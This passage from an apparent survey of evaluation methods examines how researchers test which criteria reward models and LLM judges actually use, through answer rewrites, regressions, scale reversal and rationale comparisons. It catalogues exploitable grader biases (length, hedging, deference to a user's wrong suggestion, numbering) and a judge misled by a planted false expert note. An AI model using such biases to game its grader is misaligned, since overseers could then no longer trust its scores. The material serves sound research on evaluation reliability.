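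Letting a judge check the facts may not solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can run tools and inspect the work they are grading. In one example, two judges examined the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had seen a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work. That judge scored the migration 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

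## Rewriting answers to see what moves the score

A label swap can only test criteria outside the answer. Most of what a reward model might reward, such as accuracy, length or tone, is in the answer, so testing it requires rewriting the text. Scalar reward models suit this method well because their scores usually don't vary between runs.

### Adding a property and taking it away

He and colleagues test a claimed reason by having a language model add the cited property to the lower-scored answer and remove it from the higher-scored one. The claim passes only if the lower-scored answer's score rises and the other's falls.

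In one example, the prompt gives the statement "FM systems are used for entertainment" and asks what is used for entertainment. The answer "FM system" scored −1.82. A longer answer that included the words "According to the statement" scored 2.27. The explanation being tested was that the reward model favours answers that give the source of the information first. Adding "According to the statement" to the short answer raised its score to −0.62, and deleting it from the long one lowered its score to 0.86, so the explanation passed the test.

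The edits alone can fail to expose a false claim. In the earlier toy reward model (twice the accuracy plus the length in hundreds of words), the longer answer B beat answer A by 3.4 to 2.8. The claim that B won because it was more accurate is false, since B's accuracy was 0.7 and A's was 0.9. But raising A's accuracy to 1.0 lifts its score to 3.0, and cutting B's to 0.5 lowers its score to 3.0, so both scores move as they would if the claim were true.

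He and colleagues therefore screen each claim first. A language model examines the two answers separately, and they keep the claim only if the property is clearly present in the higher-scored answer and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one. This step also selects short phrases for the editor to work on.

Testing both directions gives some protection against careless edits. If the editor also fixes typos, the lower-scored answer may gain points even when the named property is irrelevant. But the higher-scored answer is likely to gain points too, so the claim fails the test.

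### Preset attributes and double rewrites

This test builds on two methods from 2024. One of them, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), started with a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and assertiveness. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to make it worse and the rejected answer to make it better. The researchers then checked whether each rewrite reversed the reward model's preference. In an example about school exams, the preferred advice scored lower but still won when it was made vaguer, and it lost when it was rewritten to encourage cheating. The researchers combined such results over many pairs to estimate how sensitive each reward model was to each attribute.

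Whether a preference reverses depends on the original gap between the two scores as well as on the attribute. A rewrite that lowers the preferred answer's score by 1 point reverses a lead of 0.6 but not a lead of 2. The add-and-remove test avoids this problem because it measures the change in score. A preset list of attributes also can't reveal a criterion that isn't on it, such as a preference for opening with "According to the statement".

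The other method deals with imperfect rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the property with the effect of cleaner spelling. Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice, the second time to restore the property, and to compare the two rewrites. For an answer that has the property to begin with, the estimate is

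effect = r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)

and for an answer that starts without it, the two terms trade places.

A made-up example shows why this works. In it, a reward model gives every film review 3 points, adds 1 for a positive tone and subtracts 0.5 for typos. Both originals below contain typos, which the rewriter always fixes.

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
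|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.5 | Negative, 3.0 | Positive, 4.0 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Negative | 2.5 | Positive, 4.0 | Negative, 3.0 | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |

The true effect of tone is 1 point. A single rewrite underestimates it for the positive review and overestimates it for the negative one. In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, these errors would cancel, but with 80% negative reviews the average estimate would be 1.3. The double rewrite gives 1.0 every time because it only compares texts without typos.

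Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the property, and they must add to the score separately from the property. Length can easily break the first assumption. Suppose the property's true effect were 1 point, rewrites that add it came out 30 words longer than rewrites that remove it, and the reward model gave 1 point per 100 words. The double rewrite would then give an estimate of 1.3 points.

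*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate term in the training objective to absorb the changes that its controlled rewrites have in common, so that these aren't credited to the named attribute. This should account for typo correction, but not for a side effect that occurs with only one attribute.

RewardExplainer uses single rewrites, so side effects can make it reject a true explanation. Suppose a property is worth 0.3 points and the typos the editor fixes during each rewrite are worth 0.5. Adding the property raises the score by 0.8. Removing it also raises the score, by 0.2, so the explanation fails. He et al. tell the editor not to fix mistakes, but they don't correct for any it fixes anyway.

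### An explainer trained on the test's results

He and colleagues wanted explanations that go beyond a preset list and don't need a new round of edits for each pair, so they used the add-and-remove test to train a language model, the explainer. The explainer first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of answers. The explainer then wrote four sets of candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers tested them. Explanations that passed in both directions became preferred examples, and an equal number that didn't became rejected ones. The researchers trained the explainer further on these examples using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred outputs than rejected ones.

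The experiments used three scalar reward models and three explainers (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B). The evaluation used 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. GPT-5.4-mini made the edits for training and GPT-5-mini made them for evaluation, so the explainer had less chance to succeed by learning one editor's habits. The contrastive baseline adapts Jiang and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4o picks three of the 15 attributes for each pair.

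| Reward model | Contrastive baseline | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

These are the shares of explanations that passed in both directions, with ranges across the three explainers. The reward model's feedback clearly helped. On the Skywork model, the explainers started well below GPT-4o, whose explanations they had imitated, and ended above it. But their final advantage over GPT-4o was modest, averaging about 6 percentage points in three training runs with Qwen3-4B on RM-Mistral-7B. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in each run.

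An explanation can correctly identify a criterion that a reward model uses, even when the criterion is a bad one. In one example, the prompt asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.81 to a worked solution that arrived at v = 24 and 2.39 to a bare answer of v = 4, although both were wrong. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model favoured step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59, so the explanation is faithful on this evidence.

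He and colleagues also measured whether an explanation predicts the reward model's preference. A language model saw the two answers and one explanation, then picked the answer that should score higher by that criterion alone. With the trained Qwen3-4B's explanations, its pick matched FsfairX's preference 92% of the time, compared with 75% with GPT-4o's. But only 48% of the trained Qwen3-4B's explanations passed the add-and-remove test. An explanation can predict the preference by describing any visible difference that favors the preferred answer, even one that didn't affect the score, so this measure is weak evidence of what caused the preference.

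### What a pass is worth

Any change in the predicted direction counts as a success, however small. For the prompt "Why are waves always on land?", the two answers scored 4.63 and −4.16. The explanation was that the higher-scoring answer invited the user to say what type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered that answer's score by 0.31 points, so the explanation passed, even though it accounted for less than 4% of the 8.78-point gap. A stricter test could require the edits to close some minimum share of the gap.

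The pass rates should also be compared with those for edits unrelated to the explanation. He and colleagues made random edits only to compare their quality with that of targeted edits, and they report no pass rate for the random ones. If a random edit raises any answer's score with probability p, it passes in both directions with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. By that standard, GPT-4o and the trained explainers do better than chance.

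But the real chance rate could be higher, because the answers were selected by score, one higher and one lower. If part of each score comes from accidents of wording, almost any rewording will tend to lower the high score and raise the low one. If each of these changes had a 60% chance, an irrelevant edit would pass in both directions 36% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o's explanations do. Running the random edits through the same test would show the real chance rate.

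It is also unclear how many of the explanations counted as failures were actually tested. Many of the published rates match whole numbers out of 900, the total number of explanations for each reward model. For example, 48.44% is 436 out of 900. This suggests that explanations rejected at screening count as failures, even though the editor never tried to add or remove them. If screening rejected 40% of explanations and the result of each edit were a coin flip, only 15% of all explanations would pass.

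Among explanations that passed the add test, 77% to 78% of those from the contrastive baseline also passed the remove test, compared with 69% to 79% of those from the trained explainers. The trained explainers' advantage is therefore almost entirely in passing the add test more often, and part of it may come from describing real differences between the answers more often. Consistent with this, a language-model judge rated how well the explanations for FsfairX distinguished the answers, and gave the baseline 0.69 out of 2 and the trained Qwen3-4B 1.64. An attribute name such as "clarity" may also be too vague to show what differs.

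Unintended changes can produce false passes as well as false failures. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only the named behaviour, though GPT-5-mini had made the edits itself. Ratings this high make it unlikely that clumsy rewriting explains most of the failures. However, a change that looks trivial to a rater may still matter to the reward model, and in all three examples printed to illustrate these edits, something else changed when the editor added the behaviour:

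- In the FM example, the answer grew from two words to six, and "system" became "systems". The remove edit shortened the other answer, so a simple preference for length would have produced the same two results.
- In the waves example, the editor put the new question in place of an irrelevant one about water on the moon.
- For "Why can cattle fly?", it was supposed to make the answer more direct. It added "No—cattle cannot fly" to an answer that had implied that cattle have wings.

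A good control for the FM example would add and remove four words that say nothing about the source.

The trained explainers passed the add test more often than the remove test in eight of nine cases. A slight tendency for the editor to improve any answer it rewrites would produce this gap. This suggests that some true explanations failed the remove test, though the data don't show how many.

### Length, hedging, agreement and style

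Some properties can be changed with less inventive edits, which makes their effects easier to measure. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent, three of them from the Skywork family, and the fifth was an older model from 2023 based on DeBERTa.

The length test used school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. A language model then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. If extra words made no difference, the reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often at both lengths.

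To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and stated the incorrect one directly. To test agreement, they left the answers unchanged and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. They counted only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer, short version | Prefers the correct answer, long version | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
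|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The four newer models lost accuracy when the correct answer was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had trained these models on data meant to remove the preference for length. The edit changed more than length, because the prompt also asked for more explanation and context, and a longer solution has more room for mistakes.

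These results also show why researchers need to edit answers as well as compare existing ones. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, AllenAI-Llama-8B tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Yet its accuracy fell by 25 points when researchers lengthened correct maths answers. The datasets differ, so both results can be true, but anyone who knew only the correlation would expect the wrong result on the maths problems.

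The hedging test is the cleanest of these because it uses a fixed phrase and no rewriting model. On a multiple-choice version of the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same wrong answer stated directly only 0.7% of the time. The penalty for hedging barely depended on the model's reliability. Even on maths questions they had ranked wrongly, the four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than 99% of the time. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception, preferring the hedged wrong answer in 63% of cases.

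Fein and colleagues also labelled answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". The label that a reward model scored highest had a correlation of between 0.00 and 0.35 with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. A developer who said these models reward well-calibrated answers would be largely wrong.

The agreement test changes the prompt, as do tests that vary a user's demographic details. All five models sided with a wrong suggestion in a sizeable share of cases, and this preference resisted edits to internal activations that reduced the length and hedging effects. Some of it may be plain disruption. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60% of the time. According to the paper's main text, these were questions that DeBERTa had already got right, so even a helpful hint made it change many correct choices. (An appendix describes them as questions that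 it had got wrong, in which case this doesn't follow.)

The evidence on style is weaker because it comes from correlations. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, which indicates how closely the answer resembles that model's style, and correlated this measure with the reward. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, though for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. But a model's typical phrasing may coincide with better or worse content. Separating the two would require rewriting answers in another model's style while keeping the content the same.

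### Training against the discovered criteria

If an explanation names a real criterion, training the reward model to ignore that criterion should change its behaviour. He et al. tried this with criteria their explainer had found. For each reward model, they took 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the results.

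For RM-Mistral-7B this left six criteria: padding, formal language, repeating the user's details, mentioning neighbouring topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. A phrase like "roughly 80–90% confidence" may therefore raise an answer's score with RM-Mistral-7B, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it with the models that Fein and colleagues tested. The reward models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a preset attribute called "uncertainty" could easily hide such a distinction.

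The researchers built the training data by having GPT-4o add one of the criteria to the rejected answer in a human-labelled pair. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better. This gave 528 to 811 pairs per reward model, which the researchers mixed with the same number of ordinary pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficially attractive answers, rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B, and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork.

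Much of that gain didn't depend on the discovered criteria, since training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data produced 60%, 71% and 60% of it. The targeted data usually made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy by 7.8, 5.5 and 0.9 points, and ordinary data produced 32%, 19% and 68% of those gains. General judging ability changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

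These results suggest that at least some of the criteria were real. They don't show that the add-and-remove test was needed to find them, since researchers already suspected that padding and assertive wording affect scores. A useful control would be to train against explanations that sounded just as plausible but had failed the test.

### Why a list of criteria stays open

If an edit changes only one property of an answer, the change in score shows whether that property affects the answer's score, in which direction, and by how much. This can confirm or refute a single stated criterion for that answer. Combining several such results into a full account of the model's criteria is much harder.

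The behaviours' separate effects don't add up to the score gap between two answers, so they can't be read as shares of it. When the question was how many legs a MacBook has, an answer explaining that it is a laptop without legs scored 3.61, and one claiming that it has four scored −3.13. The explainer gave three reasons for the gap of 6.73, and all three passed. Adding each behaviour separately to the worse answer raised its score by 1.46, 5.56 and 5.73, a total of 12.76. Removing each from the better answer lowered its score by a total of only 3.31. The three reasons probably overlap, since explaining what a MacBook is, clearing up the misunderstanding and describing its structure could all bring in the same correction.

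A more direct check would be to give the worse answer every property on the list at once. If it still scored lower, the list would be missing something. But the list might be incomplete even if the scores became equal, because two unnamed criteria worth 0.5 points each could cancel out in this pair and both favour the same answer in another.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looked for good answers that a reward model scored too low and bad answers that it scored too high. Random rewrites and rewrites based on preset attributes could find the bad answers but largely failed to find the good ones. The researchers then used the reward model itself to guide the search. A language model trained to give good answers proposed likely next words, and the search chose among them to keep the reward low and the text fluent. This produced many more answers that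 other language models judged good but the reward model scored below bad ones. The search doesn't show which property lowered the score, so each of these answers may reflect a criterion that nobody has yet thought to test.

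## Checking verdicts against the judge's own criterion scores and rubric

Rewriting an answer tests one criterion at a time, and each test needs a new edit. When a judge scores each criterion and also gives an overall verdict, researchers can check with less work how well the scores account for the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) defines schematic adherence as the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores explain.

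### Fitting the verdict to the scores

The study used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it chose one of five levels from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and briefly justified the choice. It was then told to consider how much each criterion should count for the task and to give an overall verdict on the same five levels.

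The researchers turned the levels into numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted two regressions. In the linear model, the verdict V is a weighted sum of the criterion scores C₁ to C₅, plus an error e:

V = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + b₅C₅ + e

The quadratic model adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores:

V = b₀ + Σ bⱼCⱼ + Σ bⱼⱼCⱼ² + Σ bⱼₖCⱼCₖ + e

The products let the weight of one criterion depend on the score for another, so that style could count for less when an answer is wrong. With five criteria, this model has 21 coefficients. The fit of each model is

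R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of V from its mean)

which is 1 if the criterion scores reproduce every verdict and 0 if they predict no better than the average verdict does. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values.

| Judge | Linear R² | Quadratic R² | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
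| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites the two ends of this range, with 0.10 of the variance explained for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's figure is for judging without reasoning, and it rose to 0.29 with reasoning. The paper measures each judge's sensitivity to factors outside the rubric as the square root of the unexplained share of variance, which is 0.95 for DeepSeek without reasoning (√0.90) and 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini (√0.26).

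A square root of this kind compares standard deviations, so 0.51 means that GPT-4o-mini's errors are about half as spread out as its verdicts. The paper describes the measure as a fraction of variance, but that fraction is 0.26. The difference matters because Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar use the sensitivity to decide how far to shrink a judge's scores and how much random noise to add so that the bias no longer stands out. Their method also treats everything the regression can't explain as bias.

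### Other reasons for a poor fit

An unstated criterion would lower R². If a judge gives two answers the same marks on all five criteria but prefers the longer one, the effect of length becomes part of the regression's error. But several other things would also lower R².

The judge was told to weigh the criteria differently for each task, which could lower the R² even if its scores fully explained its verdicts. Suppose it decides factual questions on correctness alone and creative questions on style alone, and each type makes up half the set. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a single regression on all the questions gives each score a weight of 0.5 and an R² of only 0.5. The quadratic model doesn't fix this, because it has no information about the question. Its gains over the linear model, 0.02 to 0.04, therefore show only that simple curves and interactions between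 scores don't explain much. Fitting a separate regression for each type of question would show whether the judge was just following the prompt.

Random variation also lowers R², but only if it enters after the criterion scores. If a judge scores an answer's style 4 on one run and 2 on the next, and the verdict follows the score each time, the fit stays perfect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated judgements at temperature 1.0 flip at a mean rate of 13.6%. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar ran their judges five times to measure such variation, but repeating the whole run mixes variation in the scores with variation in the verdict. To separate them, researchers could keep the written scores fixed and have the judge regenerate only the verdict many times.

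R² also depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose a judge's verdict is the average of its criterion scores plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. If the averages have a variance of 1, R² is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. If the answers are so alike that the variance is 0.1, R² falls to 0.1 / 0.35 = 0.29, although the judge's method is the same. This is realistic, since when *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared only ten frontier models, differences between models made up just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of test items. A fair comparison of judges would use the same answers for each and report the typical error in points as well as R². A narrow range probably isn't the main reason for DeepSeek's low R² without reasoning, since it stayed low across the settings Feuer and colleagues tried.

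When the researchers' software couldn't find a criterion score in a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened for about 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, but for 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's when it judged without reasoning. If DeepSeek's verdicts were still readable in those cases, recording the missing scores as ties weakened the fit between its scores and its verdicts.

One further result suggests that a separate unstated criterion isn't the main cause. Arena-Hard-Auto combines the verdicts into a ranking of models, using the Bradley-Terry model, and at that level the linear regression has an R² of 0.998. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking hides the judges' uncertainty. It does, but a criterion that consistently favoured some models should have survived the averaging, unless it raised their criterion scores as well. (The quadratic model's 1.000 adds nothing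 if each model is one data point, since no set had more than 12 models and 21 coefficients can fit 12 points exactly.)

Researchers could look for an unstated criterion by adding a candidate, such as answer length, to the regression and checking whether it improves predictions for verdicts that weren't used in the fit. They could then test whether length itself affects the verdict by rewriting answers to change only their length. If researchers have trained a judge to use weights they chose, they can also check whether the regression recovers those weights.

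### One impression behind every score

A high R² can also mislead. A judge that favours long answers might give them 4 on every criterion and 4 overall, and give short answers 2 throughout. Its scores for correctness, safety and style would then predict its verdicts with an R² of 1, although it had assessed none of those qualities. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities, and have documented it in human raters since 1920.

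Feuer and colleagues found signs of a halo effect. In one setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They conclude that the judges couldn't tell the criteria apart.

But answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others, and this was especially likely here because the models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers would be poor on almost any criterion. The rubric also links some of the criteria directly. It states that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeats this for conciseness. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the judge following the rubric.

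The correlations are also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's R² of about 0.10. If a single overall impression produced all its scores and its verdict, the scores should predict the verdict very well. Both results could hold if the correlations were computed from each model's average scores, because averaging largely cancels random variation.

Whatever its cause, a high correlation between criteria makes it hard to estimate how much each one counts. If two criteria correlate at 0.93, the standard errors of their weights are 1 / √(1 − 0.93²) = 2.7 times as large as they would be if the criteria were uncorrelated. The regression may predict the verdict well without showing whether correctness or completeness was responsible.

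Controlled edits can separate a halo effect from real differences in quality. If a researcher puts a false date into an otherwise unchanged answer, the correctness score should fall and the style score should stay the same. If both fall by the same amount, the judge isn't scoring the two criteria separately.

### Judging criteria separately or together

A simpler precaution is to have the judge score each criterion in a separate request, so that one score can't influence the next. Feuer and colleagues tried this for correctness, conciseness and style. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, which they take as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the problems they found. This is weak evidence, because a halo effect could produce the same ranking whether the criteria are scored together or separately. Checking whether separate scoring lowers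 the correlations between criteria would be more informative.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods with newer models on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. They judged each criterion alone and then, eight days later, whole rubrics at once.

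Judging criteria separately or together made little difference to the paper's main findings. Either way, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. They also made the same mistakes as Jev, a classifier that reads the whole rubric at once and returns probabilities without text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time when judging separately and 96.8% when judging together. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Judging separately cost about 1.8 times as much as judging together for the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, though a change in how a third party routed DeepSeek's requests may have affected the DeepSeek figure.

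These results suggest that joint scoring isn't the main source of the judges' shared errors, but they don't measure the halo effect. A halo effect could even raise a judge's agreement with human labels, because the labels may contain one too. In HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, human scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Separate requests stop a judge from seeing its other scores, but a judge that scores only correctness still reads the whole answer and can form a general impression of it.

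### Reversing the numbers on the scale

A score also depends on how the judge interprets each level. In ELLIPSE, another of the benchmarks, which contains essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human scores are at levels 4 and 5, but none of the three language models gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric text given to the models. If so, judges and raters can name the same criterion but apply quite different standards.

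Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether the numbers themselves affect the score. They reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels and kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that goes by the descriptions should now give an excellent answer a 1. To compare the two scores, the researchers convert the reversed one back:

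converted score = lowest level + highest level − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score is converted back to the original scale by subtracting it from 6. Two runs of the original rubric provide a baseline for random changes. The reversal deficit is the agreement between the two original runs minus the agreement between the original and reversed runs.

On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, some of the results were:

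| Judge | Agreement, same rubric twice | Agreement after reversal | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

The repeat run shows that Gemma is less robust to the reversal than gpt-5.4. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, and the reversal disrupts it four times as much. Without the repeat run, the two models would look equally robust.

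The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. The exception was gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench, where the deficit was exactly zero, but the published percentages suggest that this result comes from only about 60 items. The deficit exceeded the researchers' tolerance of 2 points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero.

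The numbering is therefore a criterion that most of these judges use, though no sensible rationale would cite it. The deficit doesn't show how far the scores moved. A judge that completely ignored the new numbering would turn a 5 into a 1, but its 3s would still match, so a deficit may reflect a few complete misreadings or many one-level shifts. Kim and colleagues propose scoring in both directions and averaging the results. This should smooth out small shifts, but if the judge misreads the reversed scale, an excellent answer ends up with a 3.

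*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judges' ratings with human ones and found that the numbering of the scale also mattered. For toxicity, 20% of the judge designs that used a scale from 1 to 7 had an average bias of more than 0.2 points, compared with 73% of those that used a scale from −3 to 3, which has the same number of levels. For sentiment, where negative numbers have an obvious meaning, the figures were 3% and 0% respectively.

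### Predicting the verdict without the answer

If a judge applies a rubric to an answer, its verdict should depend on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict verdicts without seeing the answer. Their main data came from HealthBench, which pairs 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models wrote answers, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion's text alone.

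The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. Guessing would give 0.50. Its plain accuracy on Gemma's replies was 82.6%, below the 89.4% that always predicting the more common verdict would have achieved on the main HealthBench set.

The judge may have considered the replies despite this predictability. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most replies will mention seeing a doctor, but few will give the exact starting dose of a second-line drug. Training the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts would show how much predictability to expect.

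Bagaria and colleagues recognise the problem and ran two tests that were more direct. In one, another language model wrote a pair of replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed the good reply and failed the bad one in 37.7%, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Coin-toss verdicts would produce each of the first two outcomes 25% of the time. The judge was right on about 60% of individual replies, so its verdicts did depend on the replies, but weakly. Some replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

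The other test kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for Llama's. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were fails, with Gemma's replies failing both the criterion and its opposite in 82.4% of cases. The low flip rates may be less of a problem than they seem, because both fails can be correct. For example, a reply that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". A stricter test would use exact negations, such as "does not give the correct dose", so that every reply meets one version and fails the other.

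### An audit of human graders

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, asked similar questions about human explanations for grades. They collected 400 grading records from 10 expert tutors who had marked 100 narrative essays. Each record contained the tutor's rubric assignments and the passages they cited as evidence. The researchers turned the records into knowledge graphs, which link these items, and reconstructed each score from its graph. They then repeated this with one kind of information removed at a time.

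The reconstructed scores changed substantially without the rubric information but barely changed without the cited passages. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may use the passages mainly to justify scores they have already chosen.

The method can't establish this because it tests the record of the decision, not the decision itself. A tutor might read a confused paragraph, mark the essay down for organisation, and therefore give it a lower grade. If the record includes that mark, deleting the paragraph from the record will hardly change the reconstructed grade, even though the paragraph led to the lower grade. Schematic adherence has the same limitation, since it starts from the criterion scores and can't show what produced them. To find out whether the paragraph mattered, researchers would have to rewrite it and give the revised essay to comparable tutors who hadn't seen the original.

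## Comparing the judge's reasons with reference reasons

Some preference datasets record why human experts preferred an answer, so researchers can check whether a judge that reaches the experts' verdict also gives their reasons. Other studies compare a judge's reasons with a stronger model's, with the answers themselves, or with what the same judge writes on another run. Most of these comparisons leave the answers unchanged, which takes less work than rewriting them but limits what the comparisons can show about the criteria behind a verdict.

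### Rationale consistency

Wang and colleagues built their test from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several experts comment on each pair of answers. They took 250 pairs from each of four areas (general conversation, code, STEM and multilingual tasks) and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into single points, three to seven per pair. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. A second language model scores how well each reason matches each expert point, from 0 (missing or too vague) to 1 (a full match). The rationale consistency of a pair is

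consistency = total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of expert points

and a judge's overall figure is the average over all pairs. The one-to-one rule stops a judge from earning credit for several points with one broad remark.

In the Tips example, the experts faulted answer A for its missing product name, its length and its hashtags, and answer B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. o3 missed only the hashtags, so it scored 3/4, or 75%. o3-mini scored 0 because it mentioned the character limit only to praise B's heading, whereas o3 had noticed that at least two of A's advertisements were 110 to 120 characters long. (They are over the limit only if hashtags count. Without them, all four would fit.)

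The point about playing in advance counts against B, the answer that everyone preferred. A judge can therefore score well on this measure by noticing the faults that experts noticed, whether or not those faults explain the choice. The measure also leaves out most praise, because GPT-5 was told to keep only specific problems.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025. Even the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' points, and o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often. Some judges were also tested on 207 pairs of creative writing, with different annotators:

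| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
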